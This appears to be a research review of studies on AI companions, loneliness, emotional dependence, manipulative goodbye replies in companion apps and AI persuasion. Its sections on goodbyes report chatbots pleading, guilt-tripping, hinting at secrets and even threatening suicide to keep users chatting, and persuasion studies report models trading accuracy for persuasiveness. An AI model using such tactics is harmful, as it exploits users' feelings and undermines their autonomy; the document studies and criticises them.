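| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |

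Memory made people slightly more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and to feel that AI seems conscious, but a friendly manner had a much larger effect on both. Most participants still regarded the chatbot as a tool and doubted that AI is conscious. The friendly versions also led to a 4.9-point rise in agreement that AI in general, not just the chatbot in the study, really is conscious or has feelings.

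Participants thought relationship-seeking models were more personalised even when the models had no access to past chats, so a friendly manner may partly substitute for memory. A chatbot that says "I was rooting for you" sounds as if it knows the learner driver, even if it has no record of the earlier test.

This result is compatible with the experiments in which memory profiles made models more sycophantic, because those experiments measured what the models said, while Kirk and colleagues measured how people felt about it. Users may well not notice that a chatbot with memory takes their side more often. The trial also gave the model only a few weeks of short conversations to draw on, and years of stored detail might have a larger effect.

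### How far the conclusions hold

The strongest results come from comparisons within the main trial, where people were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot. Comparisons between the month-long study and the single-session study are weaker because the researchers recruited for both from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one or the other. People willing to chat every weekday for a month may have been fonder of chatbots to begin with. This affects the higher rate of goodbyes after a month and the apparent improvement among people who discussed policy, but not the rise in sadness with friendlier models or the figure of one person in 23.

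The dependency pattern is not a diagnosis. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. They define problematic use as losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite harm. The trial could not have detected loss of control, because participants were paid to follow its schedule. The psychologists also conclude that the studies did not show true attachment, which in psychology requires a person not only to feel sad at parting but also to want to stay close to the other party, turn to it in distress, and draw enough security from it to explore the world.

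Others disagree. Julian De Freitas, who studies companion apps at Harvard, argues that their users show all four signs, according to the university's summary. The evidence includes a study of 14 Replika users. People who have chosen a companion app and kept it may well have that kind of bond, even though most of a cross-section of British adults given a chatbot for a month do not. The trial provides evidence of attachment in the looser sense of a felt bond, but much weaker evidence of emotional dependence, since it did not show that anyone's need persisted once the chatbot was gone.

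Some descriptions of the trial go further than the data. The published summary of a talk by Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), refers to "addiction-like patterns". Kirk and colleagues point out two differences from addiction. A larger dose of a drug usually deepens dependence, whereas the most relationship-seeking chatbot produced less attachment than a moderate one. The trial also showed a lack of benefit rather than clear damage. They suspect harm is more likely to come from heavy use that displaces sleep, exercise or time with friends, which ten minutes a day is unlikely to do.

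Some people may be at greater risk than the trial's averages suggest. In the first version of the paper, participants who already used AI heavily reported more sadness at parting from the chatbot (by 11.4 points) and more interest in future AI companionship (by 19.9 points) than those who had rarely or never used it. Lonelier people found the chatbot less engaging but were more interested in future companionship. Loneliness and heavy use were not randomly assigned, so these differences do not establish causes. The researchers also ran 104 tests of whether particular groups responded more strongly to the combination of a friendly model and emotional topics, and none showed a reliable difference. Heavy users seem to become more attached to chatbots whether or not the chatbots are friendly.

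The choice of model also limits the findings. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so the team needed an open model, and the one they used, Llama-3.1-70B, was far smaller than the leading models even at the time of the trial. A more capable chatbot might lose its appeal more slowly. It might also give better help and so do people some good. The trial can't show which effect would be larger.

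### Where the models of 2025 fall on the scale

To compare their settings with real products, Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points per year of release, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.21.

They then scored their own steered model in the same way to find the matching strength. The median model of 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.39. The nearest of the five strengths in the trial is +0.5, where appeal, attachment and interest in future companionship were highest. However, 0.28 is almost as near to zero, the setting of the unaltered Llama.

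The match also covers only scores on single written replies. Two models with the same score may differ in wit, accuracy or how readily they agree, and any of these could change how people feel after a month. Still, if scores had kept rising at the same rate, ordinary assistants would have moved closer to the setting that produced the most attachment, even if no company had meant to build a companion app.

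## Trials of loneliness and dependence over weeks of use

Shortly before the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported a trial of how ChatGPT affects its users' social lives. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions for four weeks. Each condition paired text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Participants talked to GPT-4o for about five minutes a day and exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or roughly 11 per person per day.

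The table separates the effects of what the researchers assigned from the pattern among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

| Outcome | Text or voice (assigned) | Kind of conversation (assigned) | Heavier use (chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | no significant effect | no significant effect | higher |
| Socialising with people | no significant effect | no significant effect | lower |
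| Emotional dependence | no significant effect | no significant effect | higher |
| Problematic use | no significant effect | no significant effect | higher |

An earlier version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported that the assigned conditions had some effects. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, at least among lighter users. Personal conversations seemed to raise loneliness slightly but lower dependence. The revised analysis supersedes these findings, although news reports still repeat some of them.

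Heavier users fared worse in every condition, but they chose to spend the extra time, so this is only a correlation. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for, say, a breakup in the second week that increased both loneliness and chatbot use. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been better off without one.

### A fellow student, a chatbot or a journal

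Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with two alternatives among 296 university students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the three activities, which the team assigned at random for two weeks. Some students texted a fellow first-semester student they didn't know. Others texted "Sam", a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Before the study and on day 15, all of them completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about feeling left out or lacking companionship.

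Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the 9% drop was statistically significant. But students reported fewer negative feelings after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after writing in the journal.

Sam's messages also showed more empathy than the human partners' did, much as AI replies usually get higher empathy ratings. But students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how much support students could give, so the trial cannot confirm it.

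A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group or a party. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. These pairs had also met briefly in person before they started texting, which may explain some of the benefit. Most participants were not very lonely at the start, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. The study's chatbot, Sam, ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI has since superseded, so a newer chatbot might do better.

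### Relief that does not build up

Li and colleagues' result seems to conflict with earlier experiments by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, a bot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unemotional one reduced it slightly, and one that was helpful, empathetic and upbeat reduced it about as much as talking to another person did. The researchers attribute most of the relief to feeling heard.

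In one study, people chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that the relief from loneliness continued throughout the week but did not accumulate. For example, a person's loneliness might drop from 50 to 43 on a 100-point scale after each evening's chat but return to 50 by the next evening, leaving no lasting change after seven chats. Researchers who ask straight after each chat will therefore find a benefit that may not appear when they ask about loneliness in general two weeks later.

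A stranger and a chatbot were about equally helpful in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments but not in Li and colleagues' trial, so timing does not fully explain the results. De Freitas points out that the students met face to face and that Sam may not have remembered earlier chats. The human partners also differed, since a stranger in the same year at the same university is more likely to become a friend than a stranger in a single online conversation.

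### People who carried on as usual

The largest trial with a comparison group comes from France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. People in the AI group ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the number of participants at 12,365 and reports that the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family. People in the AI group still rated their AI conversations as pleasant.

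The researchers' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, set out competing predictions. Daily conversations might help people work through their concerns or keep them brooding. They might also encourage people to see friends or take the place of friends. The results favour the pessimistic prediction in both cases. But the researchers did not see the conversations, so they cannot tell whether the chatbots encouraged brooding, for instance by taking the user's side in quarrels.

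The comparison group also had no daily task. Thinking about their troubles every day might make people feel worse even without AI, and a comparison group that wrote about their troubles in a diary would have tested this. The journal in Li and colleagues' study partly tested it, but participants wrote only one sentence a day, which gave them little opportunity to dwell on their troubles.

Other trials have been less discouraging. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or to word games for 21 days and found no overall harm or benefit to their social lives. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion reduced students' loneliness and made them feel more connected to their university, compared with students who did not receive it. A product designed to support wellbeing may affect users differently from an assistant they choose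 themselves.

The number of participants also affects what a trial can find. For two equal groups, a common approximation is

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / n)

where n is the number of people in each group and the result is in standard deviations. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual threshold for significance. The table applies the formula to four trials.

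| Trial | Comparison | People per group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatbot or word games | about 92 | 0.41 |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot, student or journal | about 99 | 0.40 |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or two kinds of voice | 327 | 0.22 |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily AI conversations or usual behaviour | about 6,180 | 0.05 |

These figures are approximate because dropout makes a trial less sensitive, while adjusting for participants' starting scores makes it more sensitive. Even so, a rise in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations would almost certainly be significant in the French trial and would probably go undetected in the other three. A small trial that finds no significant effect is therefore compatible with the French result. A trial as large as the French one can also detect changes too small for most participants to notice.

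### A year on Character.AI

Trials of a few weeks may miss effects that develop slowly. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented personas such as fictional characters and romantic partners. They surveyed 439 of these users again about a year later.

People who used the app intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later, and continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing. This indirect link was small, with a user whose initial intensity was one standard deviation above average expected to score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between early use and later wellbeing.

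They also examined whether chatbots displace human company. More intensive users spent less time with people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and those who spent more time with people had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives the indirect link:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This calculation assumes that chatbot use came before the reduction in company. But all three measurements came from the second survey, so they cannot show which came first.

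The loss of 63% of the original participants could bias the results in either direction. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users became lonelier. If 20% of those 300 answered the second survey but 50% of the other 700 did, the researchers would hear from 60 lonelier users and 350 others. The share who became lonelier would appear to be about 15% instead of 30%. If people who had made new friends were the most likely to ignore the survey, the results would instead make loneliness look more common than it was. Zhang and colleagues correct for who returned in their models of later chatbot use, but any such correction relies on assumptions about people who did not answer.

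Drop-out is less of a problem in a randomised trial if similar people leave both groups. Fréget and colleagues planned a check in case different kinds of people left each group. If more people finished in one group, the researchers would run the analysis twice, removing the surplus from that group by excluding its highest scorers the first time and its lowest scorers the second. A result that held in both analyses would not depend on who left.

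A second year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Increased social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Use did not significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection, but feeling less connected predicted more use. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and warned against calling them a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could drive both chatbot use and loneliness. Since the findings depend on the measure and the analysis was exploratory, the evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is somewhat stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

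### What dependence questionnaires count

Researchers usually measure dependence by asking people how much they agree with each statement in a list and adding up the answers. Many of these lists adapt ideas from research on addiction. Someone might agree with a statement such as "I use the chatbot more and more" because of a growing emotional need, or because they are revising for a driving test.

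Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, compared such questionnaires with what users think dependence is. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 described themselves as dependent, but their scores on existing measures did not indicate dependence. Self-described dependence correlated more strongly with how often they used chatbots (0.53) than with using them to manage feelings (0.35). Self-described dependent users tended to disagree that they used chatbots to manage their feelings, with a median response of 2 out of 5.

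Participants described dependence in their own words as constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing over tasks they could do themselves. They worried about losing skills and confidence. This kind of reliance may be a real problem, but it is not emotional dependence, and a single score that combines the two could rise because someone has started using a chatbot to write their emails.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding pure role-play. They looked for signs of "emotional overreliance", meaning reliance that had become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 12 histories (10.5%).

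A researcher who counted every history with a warning sign would therefore report six times as many cases as one who required visible harm. OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment also depends on where the threshold is set. Transcripts miss some harm, since a user who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly recommend responding to repeated and combined signs rather than to a single message.

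### From a tense email to a confidant

Much of the concern about dependence focuses on people who go looking for an artificial companion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that many people arrive there by accident. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. A person uses a general assistant for a task, such as writing a tense email to a colleague, and mentions being upset.
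2. The assistant responds with more understanding than the person expected.
3. The person comes to think of AI as a good source of support.
4. Next time they are upset, they are more likely to choose AI and less likely to choose a friend, and each good experience strengthens the habit.

The main evidence comes from the same 981 people who took part in the OpenAI and MIT trial. At the start and end, researchers asked whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal conversations, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned open-ended conversations, the preference for humans fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

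Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this pattern is better evidence than a correlation with heavy use. But the participants who changed most discussed personal matters because the researchers told them to, not because their conversations drifted that way. The open-ended group is a fairer test of the argument, and its preference for humans fell by about half as much. That preference hardly changed in the non-personal group, whose conversations were closest to those of someone who uses AI only for tasks.

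A stated preference may also not change what people do. The trial found that conversation topic had no significant effect on dependence, loneliness or socialising. After a month of discussing personal matters with ChatGPT, participants may just have learned that they could do so. The steering-vector trial likewise found greater interest in future AI companionship but no measurable change in social health. Both results could be early signs of a slow shift, or attitudes may have changed with no further effect.

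The Character.AI survey somewhat supports the idea of gradual change. More intensive use at the start predicted more companionship use a year later (standardised coefficient 0.32). Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number whose descriptions of the relationship included companionship rose from 173 to 217. However, these figures leave out the 108 people who had quit Character.AI, and people who choose an app for its invented characters differ from those who use an assistant for tasks such as writing emails.

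### Who appears most at risk

Fang and colleagues found more emotional dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it. Part of this link may come from overlapping questions, because being drawn to a chatbot as a social partner is close to what an emotional dependence scale measures.

ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports on a Stanford University study of Character.AI users, in which AI relationships appeared to reinforce loneliness particularly among people with limited social networks. Hours of use alone may be a poor warning sign. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness, although their full model explained about half of the variation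 in it.

These correlations do not establish that a small social network makes chatbots more harmful. A better test is to compare how being assigned a chatbot affects lonely people and others. Kirk and colleagues found no reliable differences in this effect in the steering-vector trial. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare people above and below a set level of loneliness in their much larger sample.

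De Freitas also expects greater risks for older people who have lost relatives or pets, and for adolescents, whose sensitivity to social signals develops before their impulse control. These predictions rest on psychological theory. The trials described here recruited adults and university students, so they provide little evidence about younger teenagers.

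## Goodbye messages and personalised arguments: two tests of manipulation

Trials lasting several weeks measure how people fare with a chatbot, but not whether it influences them fairly. Much influence is fair, including persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh. If a chatbot advises the learner driver to wait before rebooking because the examiner's report lists four serious faults, the learner can read the report and decide whether the advice makes sense. Manipulation instead exploits a person's feelings or weaknesses. "Don't go to bed yet, I'll be so lonely" is manipulative when a chatbot says it, because the chatbot won't spend the evening alone.

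An appeal to feelings is not always manipulative. A warning about driving after a night shift may frighten the learner, but fear is a sensible response to a real danger. A chatbot can also use personal details either to give the learner a reason, as in "Book an afternoon slot, since you work nights", or to apply pressure, as in "You've always been scared of failing, so buy the premium course tonight".

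### Does manipulation need intent?

Suppose a developer trains a companion app by rewarding it only for each further message a user sends. During training, users who read "Sleep well" leave, while many who read "Wait, there's something I never told you" write back. Training therefore makes the second reply more common, even though nobody wrote it or asked for it and the model may not have anything like a plan.

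Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. One argument for requiring intent is that manipulation is like lying. Someone who says something false by mistake has not lied, so by the same reasoning, a program that accidentally makes a user feel guilty has not manipulated them. Few people would call it manipulation when a toddler's crying at the nursery door delays a parent.

The weakness of this argument is that training made the companion's reply common because it worked on earlier users' curiosity. The reply is therefore not an accident, as it would be if a glitch had produced the same sentence once. On this view, a reply can be manipulative because of why training favoured it, whatever the model's intent. This is the more convincing position, so the definition above doesn't mention intent. Intent still matters for blame, since a developer who sees the reply in the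 data and chooses to keep it is more culpable than one who carelessly failed to foresee it.

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Center for Democracy and Technology [CDT], 2026) also emphasises effects. It defines dark patterns as deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. Some of these choices are plainly deliberate, such as the screen 404 Media describes in the companion app Cute AI, which shows users a plea to stay when they try to close the chat. It is harder to establish why a language model produces a particular sentence. The sentence could come from training for engagement, from a developer's instructions, or from the fiction and role-play in the model's training data, where lovers often plead with each other to stay.

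### Saying goodbye to six apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The user has just said what they want, so it is easy to see whether the reply respects it. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said they were leaving, and were more likely to do so after longer conversations.

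The researchers then held 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They used new accounts or fresh chats so that an app's memory of one conversation could not affect the next. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, which offer many characters, they picked popular ones at random. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. The apps were real, but the researchers supplied the user's side of each conversation, including the goodbyes that the paper's abstract calls "real farewells".

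Two coders independently sorted the replies into six categories and agreed on almost all of them. The table gives each category's share of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to 107% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
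| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, used none. The widely quoted average of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish. The abstract applies it to all 1,200 replies, but the correct figure for all six apps is 31%. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that the number was much larger than the team had expected.

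Some readers may not count premature exit as manipulation, since a polite host might also say "You're leaving already?" Without that category, about 25% of goodbyes to the five apps would still have received a reply with some other tactic. The average also gives each app equal weight, although their audiences differ in size. In a later paper, De Freitas lists 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. Weighted by those numbers, the average for the three is also about 25%.

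Flourish's result is unlikely to be luck. If an app used these tactics in 1.5% of its replies, the chance of seeing none in 200 would be about 5%, so Flourish's true rate in such conversations is probably below 1.5%. A companion can therefore let people leave, and De Freitas and colleagues conclude that manipulative design is not inevitable. But we can't tell from one app which decision made the difference, because Flourish has a different purpose from the others and may also differ in its model, instructions and characters. We also can't tell whether an app that avoids these tactics can keep as many customers.

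General-purpose models can also let users end a conversation. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, includes a conversation in which a user wants to get a receipt and leave. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, provides the receipt and does not try to prolong the chat.

### How much longer people stayed

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then sent a goodbye and received one of six randomly assigned replies. One was a friendly farewell, and each of the other five used a tactic from the apps. Participants could then leave at once by clicking an "End Conversation" button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table gives averages for what they did next.

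| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the friendly farewell. The paper's claim of "up to 14x" more engagement comes from the messages in the last row, where the increase is (3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23, or about 14.7 times the friendly-farewell figure. The ratio is large because hardly anyone writes again after a friendly farewell. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds.

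Some of that gain comes from the wording. A person who reads "I want to say one more thing" has to reply to find out what it is, whereas "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer. The participants also did not choose when to leave. The software told them that their required time was over and that they would now say goodbye, so they may have had less reason to hurry than someone who needs to sleep. Both features probably make the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. But Jessie was a stranger, and a companion of two years might be harder to leave.

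The results still show what would happen if an app were trained only to keep people talking. If each second a user stayed after saying goodbye earned one point, the friendly farewell would earn 16 points and the hint of a secret would earn 98, so training would favour the hint even if nobody had thought of it.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or keen to continue they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint of one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that people sent short, sharp answers. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. The lack of guilt is not surprising after 15 minutes with a new chatbot, and it is weak evidence about people who have grown attached to one.

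The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had written back. In 75% the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. Some comforted a chatbot that had just pleaded with them, and one offered to return after 8 p.m. People may therefore stay in a conversation out of politeness, even when they are not curious or angry.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested curiosity more closely. Participants chatted for either five or 15 minutes before receiving the friendly farewell or the hint. The hint worked equally well after short and long chats. Among those who had chatted for 15 minutes, it raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57.

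This is good evidence that greater enjoyment did not keep people there. The score of 57 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so it doesn't mean they disliked staying. The researchers assigned the replies at random but not people's feelings, and people who were more curious also tended to expect more enjoyment (correlation 0.74). Curiosity is the most likely explanation for the hint's effect, but the experiment can't fully separate it from other reactions.

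A friend who says "one more thing" usually has something to add, and the listener can decide whether to hear it. A chatbot that uses the same words because they delay people is exploiting curiosity, even if something worthwhile follows. De Freitas and colleagues count the tactic as manipulative because people stay longer than they intended without enjoying themselves more. That test is too broad by itself, since a warning about a gas leak would also count as manipulative.

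### The tactic that customers forgive

A company might hesitate to use these replies if they drove customers away. In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving one of them from an invented app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. After the hint of one more thing, it was 43, so the tactic that kept people longest did not significantly change their intention to stop using the app compared with the neutral reply.

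In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. The experiment supports a slightly different conclusion, because participants rated every tactic, including this one, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed the manipulation to some extent but not minded it enough to leave the app.

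Recognising a tactic may still offer some protection. According to De Freitas (2026), in a talk also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive manipulative intent. A warning about the tactic could therefore help more than a reminder that the companion is a machine. Michal Luria, a co-author of the CDT report, tells Karpas that almost all users already know they are talking to a machine, and that knowing it does not change how they respond.

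### Goodbyes in longer relationships

People who have spent months with a companion describe stronger pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, 13 of whom also shared extracts from their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. When a man using ChatGPT mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

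In the most serious case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up. The user was frightened, although she knew the companion was not a real person. Another user had created the companion and based it on a character in a novel who has a mental illness. The threat may have come from the companion's description rather than from training to retain customers. Whatever its origin, the pressure on the user was the same, and the company could have blocked such threats.

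Chen and Hiniker argue that these products are designed to hold on to their users. Their interviews show that the behaviour occurs and how users experience it, but not how common it is or what the companies intended. They recruited partly by contacting people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and these people may have had unusually intense experiences. Some participants liked behaviour that others found oppressive.

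*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companions, recommends making companions easy to leave. Conversations should end naturally, and a companion should not express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. Users should also be able to delete its memories or leave without guilt. A chatbot can follow this advice and still be warm. "Sleep well, and good luck with the roundabouts" is friendly and personal, and it lets the learner go to bed. New York's 2026 law on chatbots and children makes some of these recommendations legal duties.

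### Character.AI changes hands

The audit describes the apps as they were in 2025, and their replies may have changed since. Character.AI's circumstances have changed. It stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Early in 2026 it settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. In October the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy and would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward.

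On 2 December, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its app, brand and AI models. The company values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and expects the platform to continue (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, and the deal includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that the bidder was formed in November with backing from Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The sale still faces a court hearing this month.

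The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of Character.AI users' chats. About 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the bidder's opening offer of $10 million put no privacy limits on the buyer. People told the chatbot characters about their fears, families and love lives, and the privacy objection stands whatever a buyer does with the chats. Researchers have begun to test the separate question of how far such knowledge would also help someone change a person's mind.

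### Debating an opponent who knows your age and politics

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people take part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. Participants stated how far they agreed with a proposition before and after the debate, which the researchers used to measure whether they had moved towards the opponent's side.

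Compared with a human opponent who had no personal data, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81.7% (95% confidence interval 26.3% to 161.4%). Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, which was not statistically significant. When human opponents had the same data, the odds were lower than when they did not, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

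The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 has 900 participants and an almost identical increase of 81.2%. A simple formula makes this increase in odds easier to interpret:

share of unequal pairs won by GPT-4 = odds ratio / (1 + odds ratio)

An 81.2% increase in the odds is an odds ratio of 1.812, which converts to a probability of 64.4% (1.812 / 2.812). So when the two debaters were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. For GPT-4 without the data, the preprint's odds ratio of 1.213 gives about 55%.

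Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 is a better way to measure what the personal data added, because the headline figure compares a model with people. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives 1.50, so personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%. This estimate is less certain than the headline suggests, because the intervals around both figures are wide. With about 150 debates in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 standard deviations or more, by the approximation used earlier for the loneliness trials. When the true effect is smaller than that, an experiment tends to reach significance only if chance has exaggerated the effect.

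### Seventy-seven thousand political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a far larger test. Across three experiments, 76,977 people discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers compared several ways of making a model more persuasive, including giving it information about the participant, training it to persuade, and instructing it to use particular strategies.

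Training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Personalisation changed people's views by less than one additional point on a 100-point scale. Models became more persuasive largely by making more factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion also made those claims less accurate.

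That last result makes it harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. A model that lists true facts gives people reasons they can weigh. If some of its claims are false, people are weighing bad reasons, and few can check a dozen claims during a conversation. This is closer to deception than to emotional pressure, and the model can do it without knowing anything about the person.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results seem to. Salvi and colleagues compared models with human debaters and reported odds, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with one another and reported points on a scale. A large change in odds can go with a small change in opinion. Suppose 30 in 100 people move towards an untailored argument, odds of 0.43. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 0.64, or 39 people in 100, and each of the extra nine may have moved only slightly.

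GPT-4 also had only a few short turns in a structured debate, where choosing the right argument for a particular opponent may matter a good deal. By contrast, a model that produces many facts may already include whatever would persuade that person, and so gain little from knowing who they are. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it.

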